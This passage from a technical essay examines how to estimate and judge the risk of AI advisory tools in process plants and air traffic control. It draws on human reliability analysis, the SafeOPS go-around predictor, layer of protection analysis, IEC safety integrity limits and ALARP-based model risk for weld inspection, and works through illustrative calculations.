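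Work on dependence between human errors may supply some of the missing structure. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, replace the fixed levels of dependence with a network of causes. They separate the direct effect of one action on the next from the effects of shared conditions and of a changing situation. For the panel operator, these would be reading the advice, relying on the same false signal as the adviser, and facing a fuller vessel because she followed an earlier suggestion. The NRC has also developed a model of how a first failed action changes the context of later ones. Both approaches concern human actions, so an analyst would have to add the machine.

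In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), who works on the Halden project, doubts that AI needs new methods at all. He argues that the human's role towards the technology matters, not how engineers built it. Most modern methods start from the human, so he thinks analysts can still use them, although automation in general may create new failure modes. He is probably right about the structure of these methods, since they can already describe the error of following a wrong diagnosis. But a multiplier for a poor display is little help in estimating how often people accept a fluent but false explanation.

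Bye also suggests what he calls a wild idea, a system that mixes good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. In a training simulator, such a system would also produce the missing data, because the trainers would know which advice was bad.

An analyst needs a list of what can go wrong before estimating probabilities. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) draw the human's and the machine's decisions as two linked loops and examine every point where information passes between them. In their invented example, an AI recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. The recommendation might change too often or take too long to understand, and the controller might then ignore it or follow it blindly. The method gives no probabilities, but it finds errors that a test of the AI's accuracy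 would miss.

### SafeOPS: tracing a prediction through a risk model

SafeOPS, a European research project, carried out this exercise for a real machine-learning tool that predicted *go-arounds*, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. A go-around is a normal and safe manoeuvre, but at a busy airport the aircraft may climb towards one that has just taken off from the same runway. The pilots are busy flying, so the controller may learn of the go-around tens of seconds late. A warning while the aircraft is still a few miles from the runway would give the controller time to plan.

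*D3.2 Integrated risk framework* (Abate and Humm, 2022) starts from EUROCONTROL's Accident-Incident Model, a set of fault trees for different kinds of accident. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures defeat a barrier. For example, an aircraft enters an occupied runway if the controller issues a wrong clearance and the pilot fails to notice. When two failures must both occur, the model assumes they are independent and multiplies their probabilities.

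The project team chose the trees for runway collisions, mid-air collisions, encounters with another aircraft's wake, and flight into terrain. It marked every event that a prediction could affect and added new events, such as "misleading go-around prediction". No existing tree covered an aircraft running off the runway after an aborted take-off, so the team drew one. It discussed the results with four or five controllers in two workshops (the report gives both numbers) and sent a questionnaire to two more. The experts knew that 80–90% of the tool's alerts would be right and that it would predict only about 20% of go-arounds.

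The controllers expected a better picture of the traffic and more time to act. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a significant amount"), the two who answered the questionnaire mostly rated the benefits at 5 or 6. One liked being able to hold back a departure that might meet another aircraft's wake. They saw little or no gain in avoiding terrain, and one noted that watching the predictions would take time.

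The analysis also found three ways in which the tool could cause harm:

- After a false alert, a controller might let a vehicle or another aircraft cross the runway, expecting the arriving aircraft to go around.
- Without an alert, a controller might issue clearances in the belief that the aircraft would surely land, and have no plan ready if it did not.
- A controller might cancel a take-off already under way to avoid having two aircraft in the air, and the departing one might run off the runway.

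The controllers considered all three very unlikely. They said they never base a clearance on an assumption and always keep a second plan in mind. When the two respondents rated how likely the tool was to mislead them, they answered 1 and 2. These are informed opinions, but they are also professionals' predictions of their own good behaviour. Several mammography readers failed to notice that their aid was missing two-thirds of the cancers. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that when a system flags nothing, reviewers may treat this as evidence even when it reflects only the limits of what the system can detect.

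Beller, Özer and colleagues (2023) later tested part of this judgement in *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, a simulation of one busy-runway scenario in poor visibility with five controllers. A correct alert 4 nautical miles from the runway increased the smallest distance between the two aircraft from about 3.6 to 4.5 km. It also meant that controllers needed to give one instruction instead of three once both aircraft were airborne. An alert at 2 nautical miles came too late to change anything.

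The false alert at 4 miles had an effect that nobody in the workshops had foreseen. The controllers had said that if a predicted go-around did not happen, they would keep to their original plan. In the simulation, the controller withheld take-off clearance from an aircraft already on the runway. This left the runway blocked, so the controller had to order the arriving aircraft to go around. The two aircraft stayed safely apart, as the experts had expected, but the false alert had caused the go-around it predicted. In a log of only the alert and the go-around, the prediction would have appeared correct.

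### What the missing performance data would have changed

The fault trees contain no figures for how often the tool is wrong. Beller, Humm and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, say that the risk modelling did not use detailed performance and reliability data, and that the project was too exploratory for a full safety assessment. Abate and Humm suggest adding numbers with a procedure that EUROCONTROL proposed in another project, SAFEMODE, but SafeOPS did not carry it out. The procedure is based on HEART, which, like SPAR-H, combines a nominal error rate with factors for the conditions.

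The omission matters because go-arounds are rare, with about 3 in every 1,000 approaches. Imagine a tool that predicts 80% of them and gives a false alarm on only 1% of landings. Among 100,000 approaches there are 300 go-arounds, of which it predicts 240. But it also raises 997 false alarms among the 99,700 landings, so the share of alerts that are right is

240 / (240 + 997) = 19%

Four out of five alerts are wrong, but a controller who hears that the tool "catches 80% with 1% false alarms" could easily assume that most are right.

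The SafeOPS developers avoided this by setting a very high threshold for alerts, because controllers wanted alerts they could treat as almost certain. Their tests used 227,044 approaches to Munich, including 646 go-arounds. The second column below applies the results for 4 miles to the same 100,000 approaches.

| Per 100,000 approaches | Imagined tool | SafeOPS tool at 4 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Go-arounds with an alert | 240 | 63 |
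| Go-arounds without an alert | 60 | 237 |
| False alerts | 997 | 9 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 19% | 87% |

The same fault tree applies to both tools. Controllers using the imagined tool would face a "misleading go-around prediction" about a hundred times as often as with the SafeOPS tool, and the danger of acting on a false alert would deserve most of the attention. False alerts are rare with the SafeOPS tool, and the danger comes from the 237 go-arounds it does not predict. When it gives no alert, the chance of a go-around falls only from 3 in 1,000 to about 2.4 in 1,000.

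On these figures, a small change in behaviour could cancel the benefit. Suppose controllers handle every announced go-around perfectly, the best the tool could achieve. The tool would still do net harm if the lack of an alert made them about a quarter more likely to mishandle the others, for example 1.3% of the time instead of 1%. Two answers, 1 and 2 on a seven-point scale, cannot rule out a change that large. Neither can the 2023 simulation, because Beller and colleagues assumed that a go-around the tool missed would unfold as it does without the tool.

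## Putting the estimate into a barrier analysis

SafeOPS never put error rates into its fault trees. Process plants usually do use numbers, but in a simpler structure called *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). The analyst takes one accident scenario at a time, estimates how often its cause (the initiating event) occurs, lists the safeguards that could each stop the accident alone, and multiplies:

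accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

Bridges and Clark (2011) describe LOPA as a simplified method that gives an order-of-magnitude estimate, and its inputs are no more precise. For example, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) has a table of typical layers that lists published PFDs for relief valves from 0.1 to 0.00001 and uses 0.01 for screening.

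Engineers also run the calculation backwards to find how much risk reduction a safety function such as an automatic trip must provide. They start from a target frequency and work out how much of the required reduction the other layers don't supply. The equipment users' association EEMUA notes that the fewer layers there are, the more the safety function has to provide. IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industry, grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A risk reduction factor above 10 and up to 100 is SIL 1, up to 1,000 is SIL 2, and up to 10,000 is SIL 3.

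A person's action can appear in a LOPA as the initiating event, such as opening the wrong valve, or as a protection layer, such as responding to an alarm. Machine advice has no entry of its own, so its effect has to be included in the numbers for another entry.

### Three places where advice changes the numbers

Advice can create demands. On a quiet day an adviser recommends a higher feed rate, the operator agrees, and the vessel starts to fill faster than it drains. No equipment has failed, so a team that works from a list of equipment faults will miss this scenario. It needs its own initiating event, "operator carries out a hazardous suggestion", with a frequency of

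suggestions per year × share that are hazardous × share of those that operators accept

IEC requires the specification of each safety function to state the assumed sources of demand and their rate. These sources should include any adviser that can push the plant towards a trip. HSE similarly advises that where failures of ordinary control systems can raise the demand rate on a safety system, designers should have considered how and how often those control systems fail.

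Advice can also change the operator's PFD in scenarios that the analysis already contains. The conditional model and the experiments provide a number for this case, and Equinor's idea of AI as a performance-shaping factor for human tasks also applies here.

The remaining route is through maintenance and testing. Testing a trip less often raises its PFD, and therefore the frequency of every accident it guards against, including those on which the adviser never comments. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) recommends extending test intervals only on reliability data from the plant's own operation, not on manufacturers' data, which often show far fewer failures than occur in the field. (The current revision, the sixth, is Offshore Norge's *Recommended guidelines for the Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*.)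 Forecasts from a condition-monitoring model seem to deserve the same caution until the plant's own tests confirm them.

### Limits on the credit an analyst can claim

Besides the maximum RRF of 10 for a barrier that a person has to activate, Markussen and colleagues report two limits that matter for an adviser. Analysts must assume that a control function without a SIL has a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in 10 years, and engineers have no agreed method for calculating the probability of software failure.

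The 10-year figure comes from IEC 61511, which forbids analysts to assume that dangerous failures of an ordinary control system place demands on a protection layer less often than 0.00001 times per hour, or about once in 11 years. HSE uses the same figure. SIL 1 begins at this rate for functions that operate continuously, so a company that claims a lower rate is claiming the performance of a safety system and has to build one. The rule is still in the current edition, and Kenexis, a safety consultancy, calls it probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard.

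The limit of 10 marks a similar boundary, because SIL 1 starts just above it. IEC applies it to the ordinary control system when that system serves as a protection layer. According to Kenexis, the current edition keeps this limit and adds another of two items per LOPA scenario. For people, HSE gives a typical failure probability of 0.1 per demand and says 0.01 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The cap of 10 that DNV reports is therefore stricter than HSE's best case.

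HSE, however, attaches conditions to any claim that operators fail on fewer than one demand in ten. The alarm system, including the operator, then becomes a safety-related system that needs SIL 1 or 2. Under the industry guidance that HSE cites, the alarms should then be independent of the process control system, and each should have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". An adviser that composes a new procedure as the plant changes, like the one on the formaldehyde simulator, can hardly provide such a response. To make the claim, a company would need a response that the operator can carry out without the adviser.

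Each limit marks the point beyond which a claim needs the evidence expected of a safety system. The limits don't measure how often people or control systems fail.

DNV's more basic point about software, made by Markussen and colleagues, is that nobody can calculate how many serious weaknesses a program contains, or whether the combinations of inputs that would expose them will occur in operation. Passing every test is insufficient evidence, and so is a long trouble-free record, because a new combination may still occur. Safety standards leave such *systematic* faults out of the calculated PFD, which may make it too low even for conventional equipment. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association cites a 2015 review by the research institute SINTEF of some 12,000 maintenance notifications, which indicated that systematic failures occur much more often than designers predict.

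The test-based bounds on a model's failure rate still hold, but they provide little information about a fault in the surrounding software that appears only when, for example, two data links drop out together. An analyst can therefore have a defensible estimate for the model without having one for the whole adviser.

### How the standards class an adviser

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, has the closest thing to a category for advisers. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts uses of AI into levels A to D. Levels A and B cover AI inside a safety-related system or used in its development. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly; the report's example is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system.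 Level D covers AI segregated well enough to have no effect on the safety function.

An adviser whose suggestions can lead to a trip is therefore Level C. Being advisory doesn't put it in Level D, because its suggestions affect the plant when an operator carries them out. According to a note, however, Level C includes techniques that clearly reduce risk and whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk. A company would have to show with numbers that its adviser meets this description, and some advisers won't.

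The technical report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for Class I, Class II needs additional requirements and methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III at publication. Deep learning models are more likely to belong in Class II or III. A Class III model has no recognised route to approval even at Level C. The scheme allows only models trained offline at every level except D, which rules out an adviser that keeps learning during operation at those levels.

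A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. The comment period for the committee draft of its part on examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* summarises the part on requirements as covering AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. An adviser backed by a conventional trip best fits the second case, though the summary does not list indirect influence separately.

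IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, may already apply to some advisory tools. An IEC presentation on the standard (2022) lists decision support tools "where erroneous results affect safety" among its examples. The emphasis is on the effect of a wrong answer, whatever the product is called.

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real plant. They start from the baseline of the vessel that can overfill (abnormal situations a year × operator failure × shutdown PFD):

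0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year

Now the plant installs an adviser that is wrong in 5% of abnormal situations. The operator fails 40% of the time when it is wrong and 2% of the time when it is right:

operator failure = 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.039

0.5 × 0.039 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002 a year

The adviser seems to have cut the risk by about 60%, and many analyses would end here. (If the company then doubled the shutdown's test interval on the strength of the adviser's forecasts, the figure would return to about 0.0004, and nearly two-thirds of the gain would be gone.)

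But the adviser also works on ordinary days. It makes 1,000 routine suggestions a year, of which 1 in 1,000 is hazardous, meaning that it would place a demand on the shutdown and that the operator would not have done the same thing unprompted. Operators accept 30% of the hazardous ones:

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.3 new demands a year

0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 a year

The total is now 0.0032, more than six times the baseline. That 30% already accounts for the operator's review, so once the operator accepts a suggestion, only the shutdown can prevent the vessel from overfilling.

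Two variations matter. If the analyst applies the cap of 10 to the operator's response in abnormal situations, the improved figure of 0.039 is inadmissible, since it amounts to an RRF of 26. The operator's PFD goes back to 0.1 and the adviser's benefit disappears from the analysis, while the new demands remain. (The cap leaves the 30% alone, because rejecting seven hazardous suggestions in ten is an RRF of only 3.3.)

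The other variation is a sensor fault that both misleads the adviser and disables the shutdown in 1% of the induced demands. The probability that the shutdown fails on an induced demand is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, which almost doubles the contribution of these demands.

| Illustrative case | From abnormal situations, per year | From routine suggestions, per year | Total, per year | Once in about |
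|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.0005 | none | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Adviser, abnormal situations only | 0.0002 | not counted | 0.0002 | 5,100 years |
| Adviser, all suggestions | 0.0002 | 0.0030 | 0.0032 | 310 years |
| The same, operator capped at RRF 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 | 0.0035 | 290 years |
| The same, no cap, shared sensor fault | 0.0002 | 0.0060 | 0.0062 | 160 years |
| The same, cap and shared fault | 0.0005 | 0.0060 | 0.0065 | 150 years |

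Without the cap or the shared sensor fault, the adviser breaks even at roughly 0.03 accepted hazardous suggestions a year, or about 1 hazardous suggestion in 10,000. At that rate, the new demands cancel the saving of about 0.0003 a year. The shared fault lowers the break-even rate to about 1 in 20,000. With the cap, there is no break-even point because any hazardous suggestion makes the result worse than the baseline.

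To support a rate of 1 in 10,000 by testing alone, the developers would need about 30,000 representative cases without a failure, which is thirty years of routine suggestions at this plant. At 1,000 suggestions a year, that rate means one hazardous suggestion in 10 years, which is about the best performance that the rule for control systems allows anyone to assume for a control function without a SIL. The rule does not mention advisers, but if an analyst applied IEC's version of it to this adviser, the lowest total they could claim would be about 0.00046 a year, only 8% below the baseline.

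The calculation ignores the possibility that the adviser might prevent some abnormal situations. Even if it prevented all of them, it would save only 0.0005 a year, and the break-even rate would be 1 hazardous suggestion in 6,000.

The volume of routine advice matters more. The adviser makes 2,000 routine suggestions for every abnormal situation, so a small error rate in routine advice outweighs a large improvement in handling abnormal situations. If it made only 100 routine suggestions a year, it would break even at about 1 in 1,000. A company could also switch it on only during upsets, which would remove the 0.003 from routine suggestions, provided operators can still work with a tool they rarely see.

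The extra demands also mean that the shutdown has to act about once every three years instead of about once every 20. To keep the total at the baseline, its RRF would have to rise from 100 to about 640, which would move it from SIL 1 to SIL 2. At 5,000 suggestions a year there would be more than one demand a year, which HSE treats as high-demand operation. Engineers then measure a safety function by its failures per hour, and multiplying by a PFD no longer applies.

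### Independence

An analyst might want to add another layer to the calculation. After accepting a hazardous suggestion, the operator will see the level rise and may well correct the mistake, and the usual PFD for an operator's response is 0.1. The new demands would then contribute

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0003 a year

The total is 0.0005, the same as the baseline, so the adviser looks harmless. The calculation hides the whole sixfold increase because it counts the operator twice, first as the person who reviewed the suggestion and then as the barrier against her own error in accepting it. With the "high dependence" formula from human reliability analysis, her chance of missing the problem would be 0.55, and the new demands would contribute about 0.0017 a year. LOPA does not allow partial credit, so the usual treatment would be to give her none. A colleague who did not see the advice and reads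 separate instruments could count as a layer.

The same double counting can happen across two diagrams. A shutdown function is to the right of the central event in DNV's bow-tie for AI, an unsafe operation, but to the left of the central event in the plant's own bow-tie, an overfilled vessel. If separate teams analyse the AI and the plant, each can take credit for the same shutdown function. Joining the diagrams avoids this, because the central event in DNV's becomes one of the threats in the plant's and each barrier appears only once.

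Equipment failures can also be dependent, and the 1% in the example is plausible. The *beta factor* is the share of a component's failures that also affect its twin, and the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association mentions 0.1 for transmitters. If one hazardous suggestion in ten stems from a faulty level transmitter, and one in ten of those faults also affects the transmitter that serves the shutdown, the result is 1%. A better shutdown system does little to reduce that 1%. One with a PFD of 0.001 would cut the contribution from routine suggestions from 0.0060 to 0.0033 a year. Without the shared fault, the contribution would fall to 0.0003.

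IEC therefore requires an assessment of common-cause failures between protection layers, and between those layers and the control system. For example, the same material may plug both the relief valves and the sensors. IEC also bars a device from serving both control and safety if its failure would create a demand and disable the response to it, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. A level transmitter that feeds both the adviser and the trip raises the same problem, because one fault could produce a bad suggestion that the operator follows and also keep the trip from responding. The Norwegian guidance says that no signals should pass from the process control system to a safety system, with limited exceptions that need special safeguards. Under that rule, an adviser should be able to read from the trip but not write to it.

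The operator can still override the trip on the adviser's advice. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association recommends considering passwords, time limits and automatic records for overrides and, for SIL 3 functions, removing the override option if feasible. These are ordinary precautions, but when an adviser is in use they also protect against a common-cause failure that acts through the operator's judgement.

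Detection is harder to keep separate. Every barrier on the right of DNV's bow-tie depends on detection, except the rules that limit the damage. Markussen and colleagues warn that readings from the process are not always enough, because poor data can mislead the software and the operator in the same way. They also think that understanding the process will usually help an operator more than understanding how the AI works, which is a reason for training courses to focus less on neural networks.

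The Norwegian guidance allows credit for automatically comparing the safety system's transmitters with those of the control system and raising an alarm when they differ. Engineers may assume that this catches at most 90% of dangerous transmitter faults, or at most 97% if they have done a detailed analysis. But two transmitters that are wrong in the same way give matching readings, so the comparison is weakest against the shared fault in the example. Under the guidance, analysts should look for common maintenance, a common supplier, and a common impulse line, the small pipe that carries pressure to the instruments.

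### Four strategies for software risk

Engineers dealt with unreliable software long before machine learning. Markussen and colleagues group their methods into four strategies and argue that these also apply to AI, because an AI error is often just another way for software to put a system in a bad state.

| Strategy | On the vessel | Main weakness against bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Independent control function | A separate controller takes over the level | Someone may have to notice the problem and switch over in time |
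| Independent safety function | A trip stops the feed, automatically or by hand | The automatic version sees only what its sensors measure; the manual one needs an alert operator |
| Operational restrictions | Nobody may stand near the relief and flare lines | The vessel overfills as often as before |
| High-integrity development | Engineers build the software to the standard of an aircraft control system | Very expensive, and methods for machine learning are immature |

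Independent control functions matter most where stopping is itself dangerous, as on a drilling rig that holds its position with thrusters. An adviser is usually separate from the control system, which can therefore still bring the process back to safety after bad advice. But if the advice has led to an unsafe state that triggers no alarm, the operator must understand the process very well to recognise the danger.

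For the vessel, an automatic safety function is the easiest barrier to defend. If pressure, temperature and level fully describe the safe range, a company can argue that the shutdown will act whatever the AI does. DNV adds that the AI should learn not to challenge the limits, to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. A stronger reason, from the worked example, is that each challenge is another chance for the shutdown to fail. A company may be right that the shutdown will catch any single piece of bad advice and still overlook a sixfold rise in risk from repeated challenges.

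The manual version is much weaker. If the vessel had only a shutdown button, and the operator who accepted the advice were the one who had to press it, there would be no barrier against the 0.3 hazardous suggestions accepted each year. Markussen and colleagues therefore say that a new advisory function may force a plant to replace manual activation with automatic activation, which requires more sensors and more complex logic. The cost of the adviser then includes the cost of a better safety system. Havtil's *AI on the fast track* also reports their suggestion that the industry look into automatic detection of unsafe conditions caused by AI.

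Operational restrictions are often the simplest way to protect people. If someone is near the flare line 10% of the time and a rule cuts that to 1%, accidents with a person in the danger zone become ten times rarer, even though the total stays at 0.0032. Restrictions also work without any detection, but they don't protect the plant or the environment.

High-integrity development is normal in aviation, railways and cars, where complex functions must work continuously and no simple trip can make everything safe. Suppliers there use certified operating systems and spread the cost over many identical products. Few Norwegian companies have experience with this. The offshore industry relies on the other three strategies, which, according to DNV, will often be far easier than proving an AI solution safe in isolation. That seems right for an adviser, but the easier strategies become much less effective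 once detection depends on a person.

### Interactions that a chain of barriers leaves out

A LOPA treats an accident as a series of separate failures. Critics of such methods object that accidents can arise from the way people, software and organisations respond to one another, even when no component fails in the way the analyst listed. DNV's own later research is consistent with this objection. Grant reports in *Offshore energy industry urged to prioritise safety in the era of AI* that the research found hard-to-detect risks from unpredictable interactions between humans and AI to be a greater threat to offshore operations than cyberattacks or AI-driven equipment failures.

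This could happen with the vessel. Once the adviser is in use, the shutdown acts every few years instead of every few decades. The crew may conclude that the shutdown will always protect them and check suggestions less carefully. If their acceptance of hazardous suggestions rose from 30% to 60%, the total frequency would almost double. Or they may grow tired of shutdowns and start to override them. In both cases, one number in the chain changes because of another, but a LOPA holds each fixed. A similar case occurred in the SafeOPS simulation, where a false prediction of a go-around led the controller to act in a way that caused one.

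A defender of barrier analysis can answer that LOPA is used only for the calculation, and that analysts can find the scenarios with other methods, such as the linked decision loops of Larwood and colleagues. Once analysts identify an interaction, they can add it to the calculation as a new initiating event, a higher acceptance rate or a common-cause term. Including two such interactions, routine suggestions and the shared sensor fault, raised the estimate from 0.0002 to 0.0062. The defender can also point out that a trip with its own sensor reacts to a high level whatever the cause, so nobody has to foresee the interaction that produced it.

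Both answers are valid within limits. The practical one fails when the interaction disables the barrier, as an override does, or when the barrier needs a person to notice something. An interaction that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total, so the calculated frequency is likely to be too low, and the method cannot estimate by how much.

Operating data can give an early warning, because demands on a trip are much more frequent than accidents. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association includes a review of the demand rate in its follow-up of safety systems. In the example, the predicted rate is 0.32 demands on the shutdown a year. If the estimate is right, the probability of two or more demands in the first year is about 4%, and the probability of three or more is less than 0.5%. If there are three, staff should suspect that the operators and the adviser are affecting each other in a way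 the analysis left out.

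## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

To decide whether a plant should use its adviser, somebody has to compare the estimate of one overfilled vessel in 5,000 years with a standard. Three standards are common. A *fixed limit* is a number that the company or the regulator chooses in advance, such as one overfill in 1,000 years. The *baseline test* requires the operation to be no more dangerous with the machine's suggestions than without them. *ALARP* stands for "as low as reasonably practicable" and requires a company to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they gain.

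### One vessel, three verdicts

Suppose an overfill does £50 million of harm, with injuries converted into money. (These figures are invented.) The company's limit is 0.001 overfills a year and its baseline is 0.0005. It is considering two ways of using an adviser:

- The adviser runs all day and has its own level sensor. It earns £1 million a year in extra production, and the vessel overfills 0.0008 times a year.
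- The adviser runs only during upsets and shares a level sensor with the trip. It earns nothing extra, and the vessel overfills 0.0002 times a year.

For the upsets-only adviser, a separate sensor would cost £2,000 a year and halve the risk. This would prevent 0.0001 × £50 million = £5,000 of harm a year, so under ALARP the company has to buy it. The all-day adviser already has the sensor. The only remaining way to cut its risk is to switch it off outside upsets, which would prevent £35,000 of harm a year but lose £1 million of production. The company could argue that a cost 29 times the gain is grossly disproportionate.

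| Use of the adviser | Overfills a year | Limit of 0.001 | Baseline of 0.0005 | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All day, separate sensor | 0.0008 | Pass | Fail | Arguably pass |
| Upsets only, shared sensor | 0.0002 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Under ALARP, the safer arrangement is unacceptable, while the more dangerous one may be acceptable. If the company had set its limit at 0.0001, both would exceed it, even though the upsets-only adviser cuts the baseline risk by 60%.

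The all-day adviser passes ALARP only if lost production counts as a cost of safety. A regulator could reasonably refuse to count it, because the same argument would excuse any hazard that is profitable enough. Combining ALARP with a fixed limit partly solves this problem, but a fixed limit alone gives a company no reason to buy a £2,000 sensor once its risk is below the limit.

The baseline test avoids putting a price on an injury, but it accepts whatever was wrong with the old way of working. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that developers often compare AI systems with people or automation that were never formally certified. A system can also pass the test on average while making results worse in some cases, as with the difficult cancers in the mammography example.

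### Putting a price on a model's mistakes

The most detailed attempt to apply ALARP to machine learning comes from Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, some of whom work at HSE. They define *model risk*, a term already established in banking, as the expected harm from a model's incorrect or misused outputs. For true states *s* and outputs *o*, it is

model risk = Σ P(*s*) × P(*o* | *s*) × impact(*s*, *o*), summed over all *s* and *o*

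The analysis starts from the decisions that depend on the model's output, because a model whose outputs nobody acts on has no model risk, however bad it is. A company can calculate the total risk of both the model and its existing method, counting benefits as negative harm, and choose whichever has the lower total.

Di Francesco and colleagues use X-ray inspection of welds as their example. An image classifier sorts each picture into one of four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (small cavities) or lack of penetration (missing weld metal). They compare three ways of working. In the first, an inspector reads every image, at £350 each. In the second, the company relies on the classifier and repairs whatever it reports. The third is a hybrid, in which an inspector reads only the images that the classifier labels as cracking or lack of penetration.

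Repairs cost £500 for porosity, £1,000 for cracking and £3,000 for lack of penetration. An unrepaired lack of penetration leads to a failure. About three in four of these failures are minor and cost around £50,000, while the rest are major and cost £240,000 on average. The overall average is therefore about £97,500. Unrepaired cracking costs half as much, and unrepaired porosity a tenth as much.

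On 246 test images, the classifier passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound, 7 of 45 porous ones and none of the 60 with lack of penetration. It also reported defects in 5 of 77 sound welds. The analysis gives each error rate a probability distribution, starting from a prior equivalent to adding one imaginary image for each of the four possible answers. The expected miss rate for lack of penetration is therefore 1 in 64 rather than zero.

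| Expected cost per image | Inspector | Classifier | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

(The porosity costs fit a test with 30 correct answers for that class, not the 37 that the paper lists.)

The inspector costs least for every kind of defect and the hybrid costs least for sound welds, so the best choice depends on the demand profile. If all the defects are porosity, the hybrid costs least when more than 82.4% of welds are sound. That threshold rises to 87.2% if the defects are all cracking, and is about 84.5% for an equal mix of the three kinds of defect.

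For lack of penetration, the inspector has the advantage only because the classifier's miss rate is uncertain. If the classifier never made a mistake on these welds, it would cost £3,000 per image, £350 less than the inspector. The imaginary miss adds about £1,500. This addition is justified because 60 clean tests are compatible with a miss rate of almost 5%, and each miss is very expensive.

The cheapest method is not necessarily ALARP, however. Take 1,000 welds, of which 900 are sound and the rest are divided equally among the three defects. From the paper's figures, the expected total is £500,000 with the inspector and £391,000 with the hybrid. But the hybrid total includes about £180,000 of failures, from seven or eight defects that the classifier passes as sound. Having the inspector read everything would prevent those failures for about £290,000 in extra spending, which is 1.6 times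 the gain and so hardly *grossly* more. On these numbers, ALARP arguably requires the inspector, even though a minimum-cost rule favours the hybrid.

All of this assumes that inspectors never make mistakes. Di Francesco and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic but defend it as the most challenging benchmark for the classifier. They are right when the alternative is full automation, because the classifier would be the cheaper choice for lack of penetration if inspectors overlooked more than about 1.2% of welds with that defect. But the assumption favours the hybrid, in which inspectors see the classifier's label, because it implies that a wrong label never misleads them. Wrong suggestions did mislead some of the doctors who received them. An analyst who adapts the method to decision support should therefore replace the perfect inspector with measured rates of accepting wrong advice and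 of making errors after correct advice.

### What another test is worth

More tests would reduce the uncertainty, but they also cost money. The *value of information* from a test is the expected cost of the best choice now minus the expected cost of the best choice after the new evidence arrives. It is zero if no test result could change the choice.

Lack of penetration shows how the calculation works. The best choice now is the inspector, at £3,350 per image. The classifier would be cheaper if its true miss rate were below about 1 in 290. After 60 clean tests there is roughly a 20% chance of that, and in those cases switching to the classifier would save about £170 per image on average. Knowing the true error rates would therefore be worth

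0.2 × £170 ≈ £34 per image, or about £3,400 per 100 images

The paper gives a higher value, £5,107 per 100 images. The difference seems to arise because its calculation assumes the company also learns in advance how expensive a failure would be, which no test of the classifier can reveal. Both figures are upper limits, since real tests never remove all the uncertainty.

Further testing of the classifier on sound welds has almost no value. It makes some errors on them, but a better estimate of its error rate is not expected to change which method is cheapest. Di Francesco and colleagues conclude that companies should test where the result could change the decision, which is not always where the uncertainty is greatest. This seems right, and it applies beyond welds. In the barrier analysis of the vessel, the share of hazardous routine suggestions dominated the estimate, so studying that share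 would be more useful than another accuracy test on upsets.

Their further conclusion, that model risk is ALARP once more verification would cost more than it is worth, is harder to accept. It leaves out the word "grossly" and treats money saved and harm prevented as the same thing. With a perfect inspector, the company already finds every weld with lack of penetration. After a good test result, it could drop the inspector and save most of the £350, but it would then miss an occasional defect. In that case the £5,107 is the value of a chance to save money, and taking that chance would make failures slightly more frequent.

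### When the probability itself is in doubt

In the weld example, the analysts know what the possible errors are and are unsure only of their frequency and cost. A new kind of adviser may fail in ways nobody has listed. Norwegian petroleum regulation accounts for this in its definition of risk, which was clarified in 2015 to mean the consequences of an activity *with associated uncertainty*, not simply probability multiplied by severity. Lootz and colleagues explain that Havtil had seen companies use the narrower concept, which works best for stable, familiar processes with plenty of incident reports. The petroleum industry has neither long experience with AI nor plenty of incident reports about it. Under the broader concept, either high uncertainty or very serious potential consequences is enough to call for caution, even when the estimated probability is low.

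Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that an adviser would bring the vessel's overfills down to 0.0002 a year. They see a 10% chance that it has some flaw they have not thought of, which would raise the figure to 0.005. The most likely value is well below the baseline of 0.0005, but the average is

0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00068

and fails the baseline test. A Bayesian might say that this deals with the uncertainty and that no special definition is necessary. But the answer depends on the 10%. At 5% the average would be 0.00044 and the adviser would pass. The two results meet at about 6%, and experts who are guessing about an unknown flaw have no good grounds for choosing between 5% and 10%. The Norwegian definition makes this weakness part of the risk description, where a single average would hide it.

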